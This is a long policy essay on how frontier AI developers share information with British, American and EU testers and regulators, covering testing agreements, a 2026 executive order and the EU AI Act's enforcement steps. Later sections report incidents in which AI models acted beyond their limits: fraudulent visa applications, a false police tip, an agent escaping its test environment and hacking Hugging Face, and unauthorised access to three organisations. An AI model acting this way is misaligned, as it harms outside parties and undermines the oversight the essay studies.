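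In the 1970s, makers of aerosol products were resisting a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the propellants that damage the ozone layer. S.C. Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using them, which showed the government that a ban was feasible. The company had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier and used chlorofluorocarbons in only a small part of its range. A developer with unusually strong safeguards could have a similar reason to show officials that such safeguards are feasible.

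A company that cooperates with regulators when its rivals do not can face a backlash from its industry. A former executive of a large retailer told Coglianese and colleagues that his firm "took a lot of hits" from trade association leaders and others in the industry after it cooperated. Coglianese and colleagues use this risk as one of their main arguments for informal contact, because rivals are then less likely to find out who talked.

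The threat of regulation can also lead a company to share information. If the company believes that a rule is coming whatever it does, keeping quiet no longer protects it, and it may get a more sensible rule by explaining how its business works. In the 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration was considering whether to regulate cigarettes. It had no authority to inspect cigarette factories, but the head of Philip Morris agreed to show the agency's staff around one. Nobody on the team drafting the rule had been inside a tobacco plant before. Coglianese and colleagues think Philip Morris was most likely trying to prevent or soften the regulation.

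A threat has this effect only if it doesn't depend much on what the company discloses. If a bad test result would itself bring on a strict rule, the company has more reason to play the result down. In the cheap-talk model, this means a larger b, so the official learns less.

AISI and the American testing body have to rely on legislators or regulators to make such a threat. The game of silence also applies to only part of what developers know. A worrying test score mainly affects the company that made the model, but a discovery that all developers' hacking tests understate what models can do affects the whole industry.

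### What developers get in return

Developers can also learn from officials. A government testing body sees models from several companies, so it can tell a developer whether an unexpected result is unusual, or suggest a better way to run a test. Governments also hold classified knowledge, for example about nuclear weapons. A company without access to that knowledge cannot check on its own whether its model's answers reveal real secrets.

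Companies value early warning of what officials will object to. Coglianese and colleagues quote a corporate vice president from an earlier Coglianese article. He said his firm's Washington staff gave the EPA data and found out what the agency was thinking, until the two were almost "joined at the hip". An AI developer that learns a month before release that officials consider a safeguard too weak can strengthen it without delaying the launch.

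These benefits encourage candour only if a company has to be candid to receive them. Coglianese and colleagues note that officials can easily reward a helpful company by returning its calls or inviting it to an important meeting, and punish an unhelpful one by doing neither. They admit that such private bargains may look just like corruption or regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. One of their remedies is to keep records of the contacts confidential for three to five years and then publish them.

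The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, liability or losing ground to competitors, and that they will "rationally limit what they share" if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. The forum has an obvious interest in lighter duties, but its prediction fits the cheap-talk model. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share safety information with one another, with limits on how recipients may use it. In May 2026 the forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

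A testing body has less bargaining power than the EPA had. If AISI stopped advising a company that had withheld information, the company could stop giving AISI models before release, and the government might well lose more than the company would.

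## Voluntary testing agreements in the United States and Britain

AISI and its American counterpart cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, so both have negotiated agreements with the leading companies. These agreements give company evaluators and government testers a regular reason to talk.

### How the agreements came about

At the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, several leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. AISI could not enforce the agreement, and Politico reported the following April that most of the developers had not yet given it pre-release access. AISI negotiated access instead. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In July 2025, the British government and OpenAI signed a legally non-binding memorandum that promised AISI more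 technical information.

The American body signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the commerce secretary had made it the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the announcement a sharp change for a White House that had prioritized rapid innovation.

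CAISI's count of more than 40 completed evaluations comes from the same announcement. It includes tests done after release, so it does not show how often officials saw a model before release. It also does not show how much information the companies gave the testers beyond the models themselves.

Microsoft signed a similar agreement with AISI. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that testing helps the company stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks and is essential to building trust in AI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. These are good commercial reasons to be tested but weaker reasons to volunteer bad news, because a company can gain customers' trust from a government test without telling the testers everything it knows.

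Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the centre behind the American agreements still lacks permanent legal standing, because Congress has not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it. A future administration could close the centre or change its job, so a company deciding how much to tell the centre's staff has to consider who might later take over the centre's files.

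### One exchange, step by step

The two sides first have to agree who may use the model, where, and what may happen to the results. CAISI says it drafted its agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. This flexibility helps if a test turns up something unexpected, although a cautious company might prefer terms that spell out exactly what officials can do.

The company usually has to brief the testers next, because testers who receive a model without an explanation will waste time. Its evaluators can explain which tools the model works well with, how long it needs for a hard task and which of their own tests went wrong. AISI asked developers for regular technical discussions of this kind. Candour matters most at this stage, because it can keep testers from repeating a company's mistakes. If the invented evaluator described earlier mentions her faulty software tool,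 the government's testers can check theirs before they begin. Otherwise, they may make the same mistake and record a low score.

The company then provides access to the model, and according to CAISI, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. If the ordinary version refuses to write code for a cyberattack, testers cannot tell whether it is able to. A version without safeguards lets them find out without taking the company's word for it. That version is also much more dangerous if someone steals it, so the company has to trust the government's security as well as its intentions.

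In the United States, evaluators from several agencies may take part in the tests. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts who regularly provide feedback. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which lets officials draw on secret knowledge of weapons. But classification can also prevent a company's evaluators from seeing a test question, so they cannot point out that it is faulty or that a different prompt would have brought out more of the model's ability.

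After testing, the testers tell the company what they found. CAISI says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", and both it and AISI can suggest fixes but cannot order them. This feedback is the main benefit to the company of cooperating, and its engineers may respond by explaining results that surprised the testers.

Publication is the least settled step. In 2024, the two governments' testers published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the American centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking why since August. A developer may find it easier to be open if its results stay private. But the public then has to rely on the company's system card to learn what the government found, and cannot tell whether the company fixed any problems.

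### The executive order of June 2026

The agreements were contracts between a small testing centre and individual companies. In 2026, the White House built a wider system around them. It had prepared an order in May and invited top AI executives to the signing, but abruptly postponed the event (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). According to CBS News, President Trump said he disliked parts of the draft and did not want to hinder America's lead over China.

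He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. One difference is that the signed order allows up to 30 days for government access. The May draft allowed up to 90, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer would be able to:

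- ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

A model becomes a covered frontier model if its hacking abilities pass a threshold set through a classified benchmarking process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

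The first item on the list comes close to informal consultation, because a company can ask officials what they think of an unfinished model. But by asking, it also invites the NSA to put the model in a category that brings government attention. A company that suspects its model is near the threshold might prefer to finish its safeguards first, although officials could learn more from an earlier conversation.

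The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A developer would want such promises before handing over a model without safeguards. But like most executive orders, this one creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. After a leak, the company would have to rely on its own agreement or on other laws.

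Law firms advised their clients to take the voluntary system seriously. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), Skadden suggested that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Taft wrote in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that taking part might become an industry norm. If it does, a company that doesn't take part will be conspicuous, whatever its reasons.

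### A framework that outsiders cannot read

A White House official said the administration had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The order had directed agencies to design it with developers. But people familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed companies on 4 August (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

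Outsiders know the framework's contents mostly from people whom officials briefed. These people told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that it covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, and that the models must also have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of these last two conditions. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

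The storage rules and logs should reassure a developer worried about theft, but it may worry more about the number of officials involved. A developer's evaluator who trusts one counterpart at CAISI may say less if her remarks will also reach people she has never met, some of them at agencies that have their own disputes with her employer.

Officials also encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. The government learns more about what the public will get by testing a nearly finished model. But by then, staff at the company may have been using the model for months, and if testers find something serious, the company has to choose between delaying the release and rushing a fix. The government also loses the chance to hear about surprises during training, which Belfield and others wanted developers to share.

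*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The White House declined to tell Axios why it is keeping the framework secret. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmarking process and does not require the framework to be public.

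There is good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model on questions it had seen. That reason does not apply to the rules on who qualifies for review or what the government may do with a company's information. The invited companies could learn those rules. A smaller developer that was not invited has to decide without knowing them whether to approach the government, so it has a strong incentive to let others go first.

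### Pressure by other means

No law requires a developer to join the framework or sign a testing agreement, but the government can hurt a developer in other ways. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware reports. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the government would phase out Anthropic's tools over six months. A federal judge later called the Pentagon's move "Orwellian". By May, Anthropic had a renegotiated testing agreement with one part of the government while it was in open conflict with another.

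In June, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which effectively took them off the market, according to Forlini. Officials then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* traces the controls to a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Government and industry had no agreed measure of when a jailbreak was serious enough to cause concern. A source familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a measure might have made the controls unnecessary.

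OpenAI then worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July. According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic faced a mixture of export-control threats, licensing requirements and negotiations with numerous agencies that sometimes disagreed that summer. Export controls generally work by requiring a licence, so the government can use an older law to impose something close to the licensing that the June order disclaims.

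OpenAI and the White House gave more relaxed accounts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that it had been "a very productive process" and that they would learn how to improve it next time. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, and the administration maintains that the order's provisions are voluntary.

Their account may well be accurate, since OpenAI did not need formal approval and Altman may have found the officials helpful. But he was speaking a few weeks after the government had taken a rival's models off the market, and his company will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. In its statement, the White House also did not say what it would have done if OpenAI had gone ahead against its wishes. A developer in that position can legally refuse, but it cannot be confident that refusing will have no consequences.

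Pressure of this kind probably gets the government more access, but it also gives companies a reason to be less candid. A company that could lose months of sales over a bad result has a strong interest in playing it down. It would still hand over the model, because refusing would look suspicious, but it might not tell the testers about the weaknesses it knows of.

The Anthropic case also supports the opposite conclusion, because the warning came from Amazon, so Anthropic could not have protected itself by keeping quiet. A company that expects someone else to find a jailbreak is better off reporting it first, preferably with a fix. This reasoning applies to models that customers and rivals can probe, but it does not help officials learn about an unreleased model or about an evaluator's suspicion that a test score is too low.

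In October, the administration went further when the Super Intelligence Force, the new White House body for AI, said that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional", according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. It was responding to incidents that Anthropic had discovered in late September and reported to the government. One of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, 19 of them in August. The Force called this use of government systems fraudulent and said it would not tolerate delays in disclosure. A State Department official said that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked its systems.

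The statement did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to report. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September. But that one-page document creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. The administration was therefore calling reporting compulsory without citing a law that required it.

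Anthropic had waited at least a week after discovering the incidents. A rebuke for lateness could lead other companies to report sooner, or to conclude that volunteering an incident brings public criticism. Their reaction depends largely on whether outsiders would have found out anyway. Philadelphia police, for example, had a record of a false homicide tip sent by another Anthropic model. When an incident is recorded only in a company's own logs, the company may be safer saying nothing until it has finished its investigation, consulted its lawyers and prepared a public statement.

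### American testers first

When the British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together, neither had to wait for the other to finish. Under the June order, however, the American government gets access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners", which it helps choose. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify, and the British government did not respond to its questions.

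If AISI does qualify but has to wait for the American review to finish, it could lose most of its testing time. Its most thorough tests take several weeks. Suppose a developer plans to release a model publicly on 30 September and gives the American government access on 31 August. If the Americans use all 30 days, AISI receives the model on the day of its release. To give AISI three weeks, the developer would have to postpone the launch by three weeks or start the American review three weeks earlier with a less finished model, which officials discourage.

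The framework is voluntary, so a developer could decline to use it and instead give both governments access on the same day. In deciding, it would have to weigh AISI's goodwill against that of an administration that can restrict its exports.

A developer that deals with one government at a time may benefit from having fewer copies of an unprotected model to worry about and fewer sets of questions to answer, but it loses an independent second opinion. If American testers misjudge a result, AISI could tell the company before the American government acts on it, provided AISI has had the model long enough. If the American result is classified, the company may also need permission to discuss it with AISI. The arrangement therefore encourages companies to tell Britain less, and to tell it later, even if they trust AISI's staff more.

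### Whom the testers answer to

CAISSI was valuable to developers partly because it was at some distance from political decisions, as a technical unit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency best known for measurement. That distance is shrinking. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help run the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

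In November, AP reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House, which may be the same arrangement. Its sources were two former officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. Critics told AP they feared the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons, or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

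The critics mainly worry that officials will be too lenient with companies, but the risk that officials will be too harsh matters as much for developers' candour. An engineer who tells a NIST scientist that a score may be too low can expect a discussion of the score. But if the scientist reports to the White House, the engineer's remark may reach people who can restrict her company's exports or cancel its contracts, and who may be in dispute with the company over something else. An informal reporting line makes this worse, because neither she nor the scientist can point to a rule on what he has to pass on.

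The practical effect is uncertain. Companies already knew that CAISSI shared results across government, and the June framework gave other agencies a role in reviews. A company might even prefer testers who can explain its results directly to decision-makers. If officials at several agencies disagree, as they did in the summer, someone knowledgeable in the White House could prevent a mistake. That advantage depends on CAISSI's staff being free to report that a model is safer, or more dangerous, than their superiors would like.

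Turnover among directors is a more immediate problem. Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. A company cannot build a long relationship with officials who keep leaving. The reported reason for Burns's removal also suggests that experience at a leading developer can count against a candidate, even though it would help a director understand what company evaluators say.

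The centre has little money to make up for this. AP puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, while Axios reported an operational budget of $15 million in the summer. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan asks of it. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This suggests that the company's main aim is not to keep officials uninformed, though it may also hope that a strong federal centre would spare it from dealing with many agencies.

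The administration is asking companies to organise more of their own oversight. On 3 December 2026, officials met the companies that had signed the September accord. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn had asked AP what role government testing would play if companies hired their own evaluators. A developer can limit what a hired evaluator sees and replace one it dislikes. If it also comes to regard CAISSI as part of the White House, it may speak more candidly to its auditor than to CAISSI.

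## How the European Union moves from informal talks to binding requests

In the European Union, the office that developers talk to informally about their models can also penalise them. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models there, and the European Commission enforces those duties through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it, so the AI Office can find out that a powerful model is in training even if its developer would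 not have volunteered the information.

### Informal cooperation

In July 2025, the European Commission described its informal channel in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The AI Office encourages "close informal cooperation with providers during the training" of their models. A "provider" is the act's word for a company that puts a model on the market. The stated aims are to make compliance easier and to get models to market on time. The guidelines do not specify which staff should take part, so a company could send the engineers who ran the tests or its lawyers.

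Both aims are narrower than AISI's. AISI wants to know how much a model can do and how far to trust the tests, whereas an official checking compliance mainly needs to know whether the company has done what the law requires. A conversation about compliance could easily end without anyone mentioning that the evaluators no longer trust a test.

The guidelines do not bind developers, so a company can decline to talk, but explaining itself early may save it work later. Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for meeting the act's duties. The Commission promises signatories more trust and will focus on checking that they follow the code. A company that doesn't sign has to explain how else it complies. According to the guidelines, it may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will understand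 less about what it is doing.

### The year before enforcement

The act's duties for new models applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission promised that during that year it would assume signatories that did not immediately carry out all their commitments were acting in good faith, and would help them comply. It also asked developers that expected difficulties to explain how and when they would meet their obligations.

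For those twelve months the AI Office, rather like AISI, could ask but not punish. A developer could admit its evaluations were not yet good enough without risking an immediate fine. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the supervision of that period "very cooperative". He is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, so he saw it from their side.

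But the companies knew the year would end in August 2026, when the Commission had said it would start using fines against developers that were not fully compliant. Only models already on the market before August 2025 would get another year. The Commission's promise of good faith also did not require the AI Office to disregard what developers had told it. A developer that admitted a weakness in spring 2026 had a few months to correct it. This suited a company that knew what to do, such as repair a faulty tool and run the test again, but was less attractive to a company with a problem it did not know how to solve. Officials probably most needed to hear about those unsolved problems.

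### Structured dialogue

The formal powers come next, and the European Commission's online text of the act sets them out in Article 91 (requests for information), Article 92 (evaluations), Article 93 (measures) and Article 101 (fines).

| Step | When the Commission can use it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Informal cooperation | Any time, including during training | Nothing |
| Structured dialogue | Before a request for information, access or measures | The act does not specify |
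| Request for information | To assess compliance, or when the act's scientific panel justifies a request | Supply the information by the deadline |
| Model evaluation | When the information received is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | Give access to the model |
| Request for measures | When necessary and appropriate | Comply with the act, reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model |
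| Fine | After an intentional or negligent breach | Pay up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Structured dialogue sits between the informal and formal steps. Under all three articles, the AI Office "may initiate" a dialogue, so it can also skip this step, and a developer has no right to insist on it. The version in Article 92 comes closest to consultation. Before requesting access to a model, the AI Office can use the dialogue to learn about the developer's internal testing, safeguards and other ways of reducing risk.

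The act does not define structured dialogue any further. Articles 91 to 93 leave open who attends, whether anyone keeps minutes and whether the developer has to answer. They also do not specify whether the Commission may later use what the developer's staff said.

The European Commission set more detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Its provisions on case files give no special protection to statements from a structured dialogue. A company facing a fine can see the documents mentioned in the Commission's preliminary findings, but it generally has no right to the Commission's internal papers. The Commission may still use information from those papers when necessary to prove an infringement. An official's note of a dialogue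 would presumably be an internal paper, so a developer has to assume that an engineer's remark could become evidence, perhaps in the official's wording.

Voluntary information can also reach other companies. Under the same regulation, anyone who volunteers information for proceedings the Commission has opened agrees that the company under investigation may get access to it, subject to protections for business secrets. For example, a developer might tell the AI Office that a rival's published test contains a serious flaw. If the Commission opens a case against the rival and puts the remark in its file, the rival's outside lawyers may read it.

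The consequences of giving a false or partial answer in a dialogue are less clear. Article 101 allows fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", in the same clause that punishes failure to comply with a request under Article 91. The clause most naturally covers only replies to such requests, but its wording doesn't rule out answers given in a dialogue. If it did cover them, a developer would face more risk than in a call with American officials, since section 1001 generally punishes lies and not omissions. A company unsure which reading a court would choose might prepare for a dialogue as carefully as for a formal reply.

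The consequences of the hypothetical evaluator's phone call depend on the listener's powers. Suppose she tells the AI Office about the nine failed tasks that her model might have solved with more time. The official can then request the logs, and her employer must hand them over. He can now check her suspicion, but her employer has to answer formal questions because of something she volunteered. Nothing in Articles 91 to 93 would let the official promise her beforehand that this won't happen.

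Structured dialogue gives developers one clear benefit. If a company offers during talks under Article 93 to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This gives the company certainty and officials a safeguard without a long dispute. But a company can reach this settlement by promising stronger safeguards while volunteering as little as possible about why they are needed. The implementing regulation limits this tactic once the Commission has opened and closed proceedings, by letting the Commission reopen them if it relied on incomplete or misleading information.

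### The formal steps

A request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the company has to supply, the deadline and the possible fines. Lawyers may reply on a company's behalf, but the company remains responsible for mistakes.

If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, where member states are represented. The implementing regulation lets the Office demand the model's weights, source code and every level of access the developer's employees have. The Office can also require the developer to switch off logging so the company can't see how officials tested the model.

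Even access on this scale would not give officials the developer's experience in getting the best performance from the model. The AI Office can ask about that experience in a dialogue or demand documents, but the documents will contain only what someone wrote down.

The steps do not have to happen in order. The AI Office can go straight to an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it makes an initial finding that the company has broken the act. A developer in informal talks therefore cannot count on milder steps coming before a serious one.

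A company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million in the EU, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. For a company of that size, a careless remark in a meeting could therefore matter far more in the EU than in California. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

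### The talks over Claude Mythos

Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding software flaws. Those organisations were to repair the flaws before attackers could exploit them. A month later, European regulators still lacked full access.

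On 7 May Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that officials had met Anthropic four or five times and wanted a complete picture of the risks to European companies and consumers. He insisted that the issue was not access itself, since the EU had laws to address these risks. The Commission could not yet enforce those laws against Anthropic, but it signalled that it would be able to demand access from August, according to the Azerbaijani agency Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026).

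Four days later OpenAI confirmed that it would give European partners access to its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată* reported that Regnier publicly contrasted OpenAI's "proactive" offer with the talks with Anthropic, which he called useful but less advanced. Praising OpenAI was a way to put pressure on Anthropic when the Commission had few other ways to do so.

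In late May Anthropic proposed giving the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access. On 1 June the Commission confirmed "several productive meetings" and welcomed the prospect of access, according to CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*. The two sides then spent months negotiating what kind of access ENISA would have and how much.

The American export controls made this harder. Euronews published *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) on 14 June. Later that month Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said she had raised the ban with the Trump administration and that the Commission was also speaking to Anthropic. According to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026), which relays her remarks, ENISA received access at the start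 of June. The Commission did not confirm any access until 10 September, when Regnier said ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that AISI had not received it either.

The Commission's new powers do not fully explain the announcement, although it came less than six weeks after they took effect. Anthropic had made its offer two months before they took effect, and the White House had since relaxed its restrictions. The prospect of a binding demand may have encouraged the company to settle the terms, but it could not have removed the American restrictions, because the Commission cannot cancel a US export control. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that an unnamed EU official admitted such delays could happen again.

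OpenAI gave ENISA access with much less friction. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, when it received Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Both companies faced the same law and the same August date, so the law alone cannot explain why OpenAI offered access sooner.

Both also dealt with an agency that cannot fine them under the AI Act, since only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for models. This may have made access easier to grant, although how much it protects a developer depends on what ENISA passes to the AI Office. Public accounts of the Mythos talks mostly concern the terms of access, so they reveal little about how frank Anthropic was about the model. The Commission did get a reluctant company to keep meeting it for months and eventually got a model,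 but it achieved this through bargaining, which a company can do in good faith without volunteering any information.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its power to request information three weeks after receiving it. Mätzler gives the date as 24 August 2026. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law-firm article on Mondaq, gives 29 August, but that is probably wrong because Virkkunen had told Euractiv by 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The later date may come from her LinkedIn post about the requests, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* dates to the following weekend.

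Accounts also differ on whether the companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", whereas Mondaq calls them legally binding. The confusion seems to come from the act's separate rules for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. Under those rules, the AI Office can issue either a simple request or a more formal one by decision. Mondaq explains that a company does not have to answer a simple request about a system, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply.

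Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction. A developer that receives a request "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. So although the August letters were simple requests, not formal decisions, their recipients very probably had a legal duty to answer. Some doubt remains because the AI Office chose a title that means "optional" elsewhere in the law. The office may have intended a gentler first step, with a decision to follow if a company refused.

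One group of letters asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models in use. The other group went to more than 30 companies and dealt with copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, these companies had neither published the training data summaries that the act requires nor joined informal compliance talks with the AI Office. Any of these companies might have avoided its letter by talking to the AI Office earlier, although publishing the summary would probably have worked too.

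On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed the article, it concerned two incidents from the summer: an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient before sending the requests. The topics Virkkunen listed match those of the August letters, so these are almost certainly the same requests.

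Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies were evasive or had guessed wrongly what officials wanted. Developers have to guess when they volunteer documents, but not when they answer a formal request. Although the voluntary documents did not satisfy officials, they may have helped the AI Office write better questions by showing what was missing.

Other developers could draw a less encouraging lesson from the episode, which is that a company can volunteer documents and still receive a demand backed by fines. OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have stayed silent, because the public already knew about the hacks. The lesson matters more for incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed, and the AI Office has tried to make staying silent about those riskier. Mätzler notes that it has opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and reports from companies that build products on the models.

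Informal contact continued after the requests. On 1 September Regnier said that the Commission was in close contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Two weeks later, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building secure environments to test advanced models itself, and was discussing them with the same two companies. The companies' engineers may therefore have been helping to plan a test facility while their lawyers answered the AI Office's questions about the hacks. Articles 91 to 93 do not require the AI Office to keep the two conversations separate, and with about 125 staff it may find that hard to do.

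The incidents also exposed doubts about when the AI Office's powers begin. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts question how far those powers reach when a model escapes from a test. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the act, argue that current rules do not cover the testing phase. Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the act from that phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

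His answer covers a model that breaks into another company's computers, but it is unclear whether it covers one that has only done something worrying in its developer's own laboratory. Such discoveries are likely during training, which is when the informal cooperation the Commission asked for in 2025 is supposed to take place. If the lawmakers are right, the AI Office depends on developers' goodwill at that stage almost as much as AISI does. But developers would still be talking to an office that can fine them once the model is on the market.

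## What the exchanges have told governments about AI

Officials in Washington, London and Brussels now meet frontier developers regularly, but they may learn nothing from a friendly meeting that they couldn't have read in a system card. To judge whether an exchange was useful, it helps to ask whether officials learned something that was not already public, whether they could check it, and whether it changed a decision. The decision could be a company's, such as adding a safeguard, or a government's, such as warning hospitals about a new kind of attack.

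Governments and companies keep much of the evidence confidential. The exchanges may be more useful than they look, because outsiders might never hear about a private briefing that persuaded a minister to act. Outsiders are also unlikely to hear about meetings that achieved nothing.

### What AISI learned about Claude Mythos Preview

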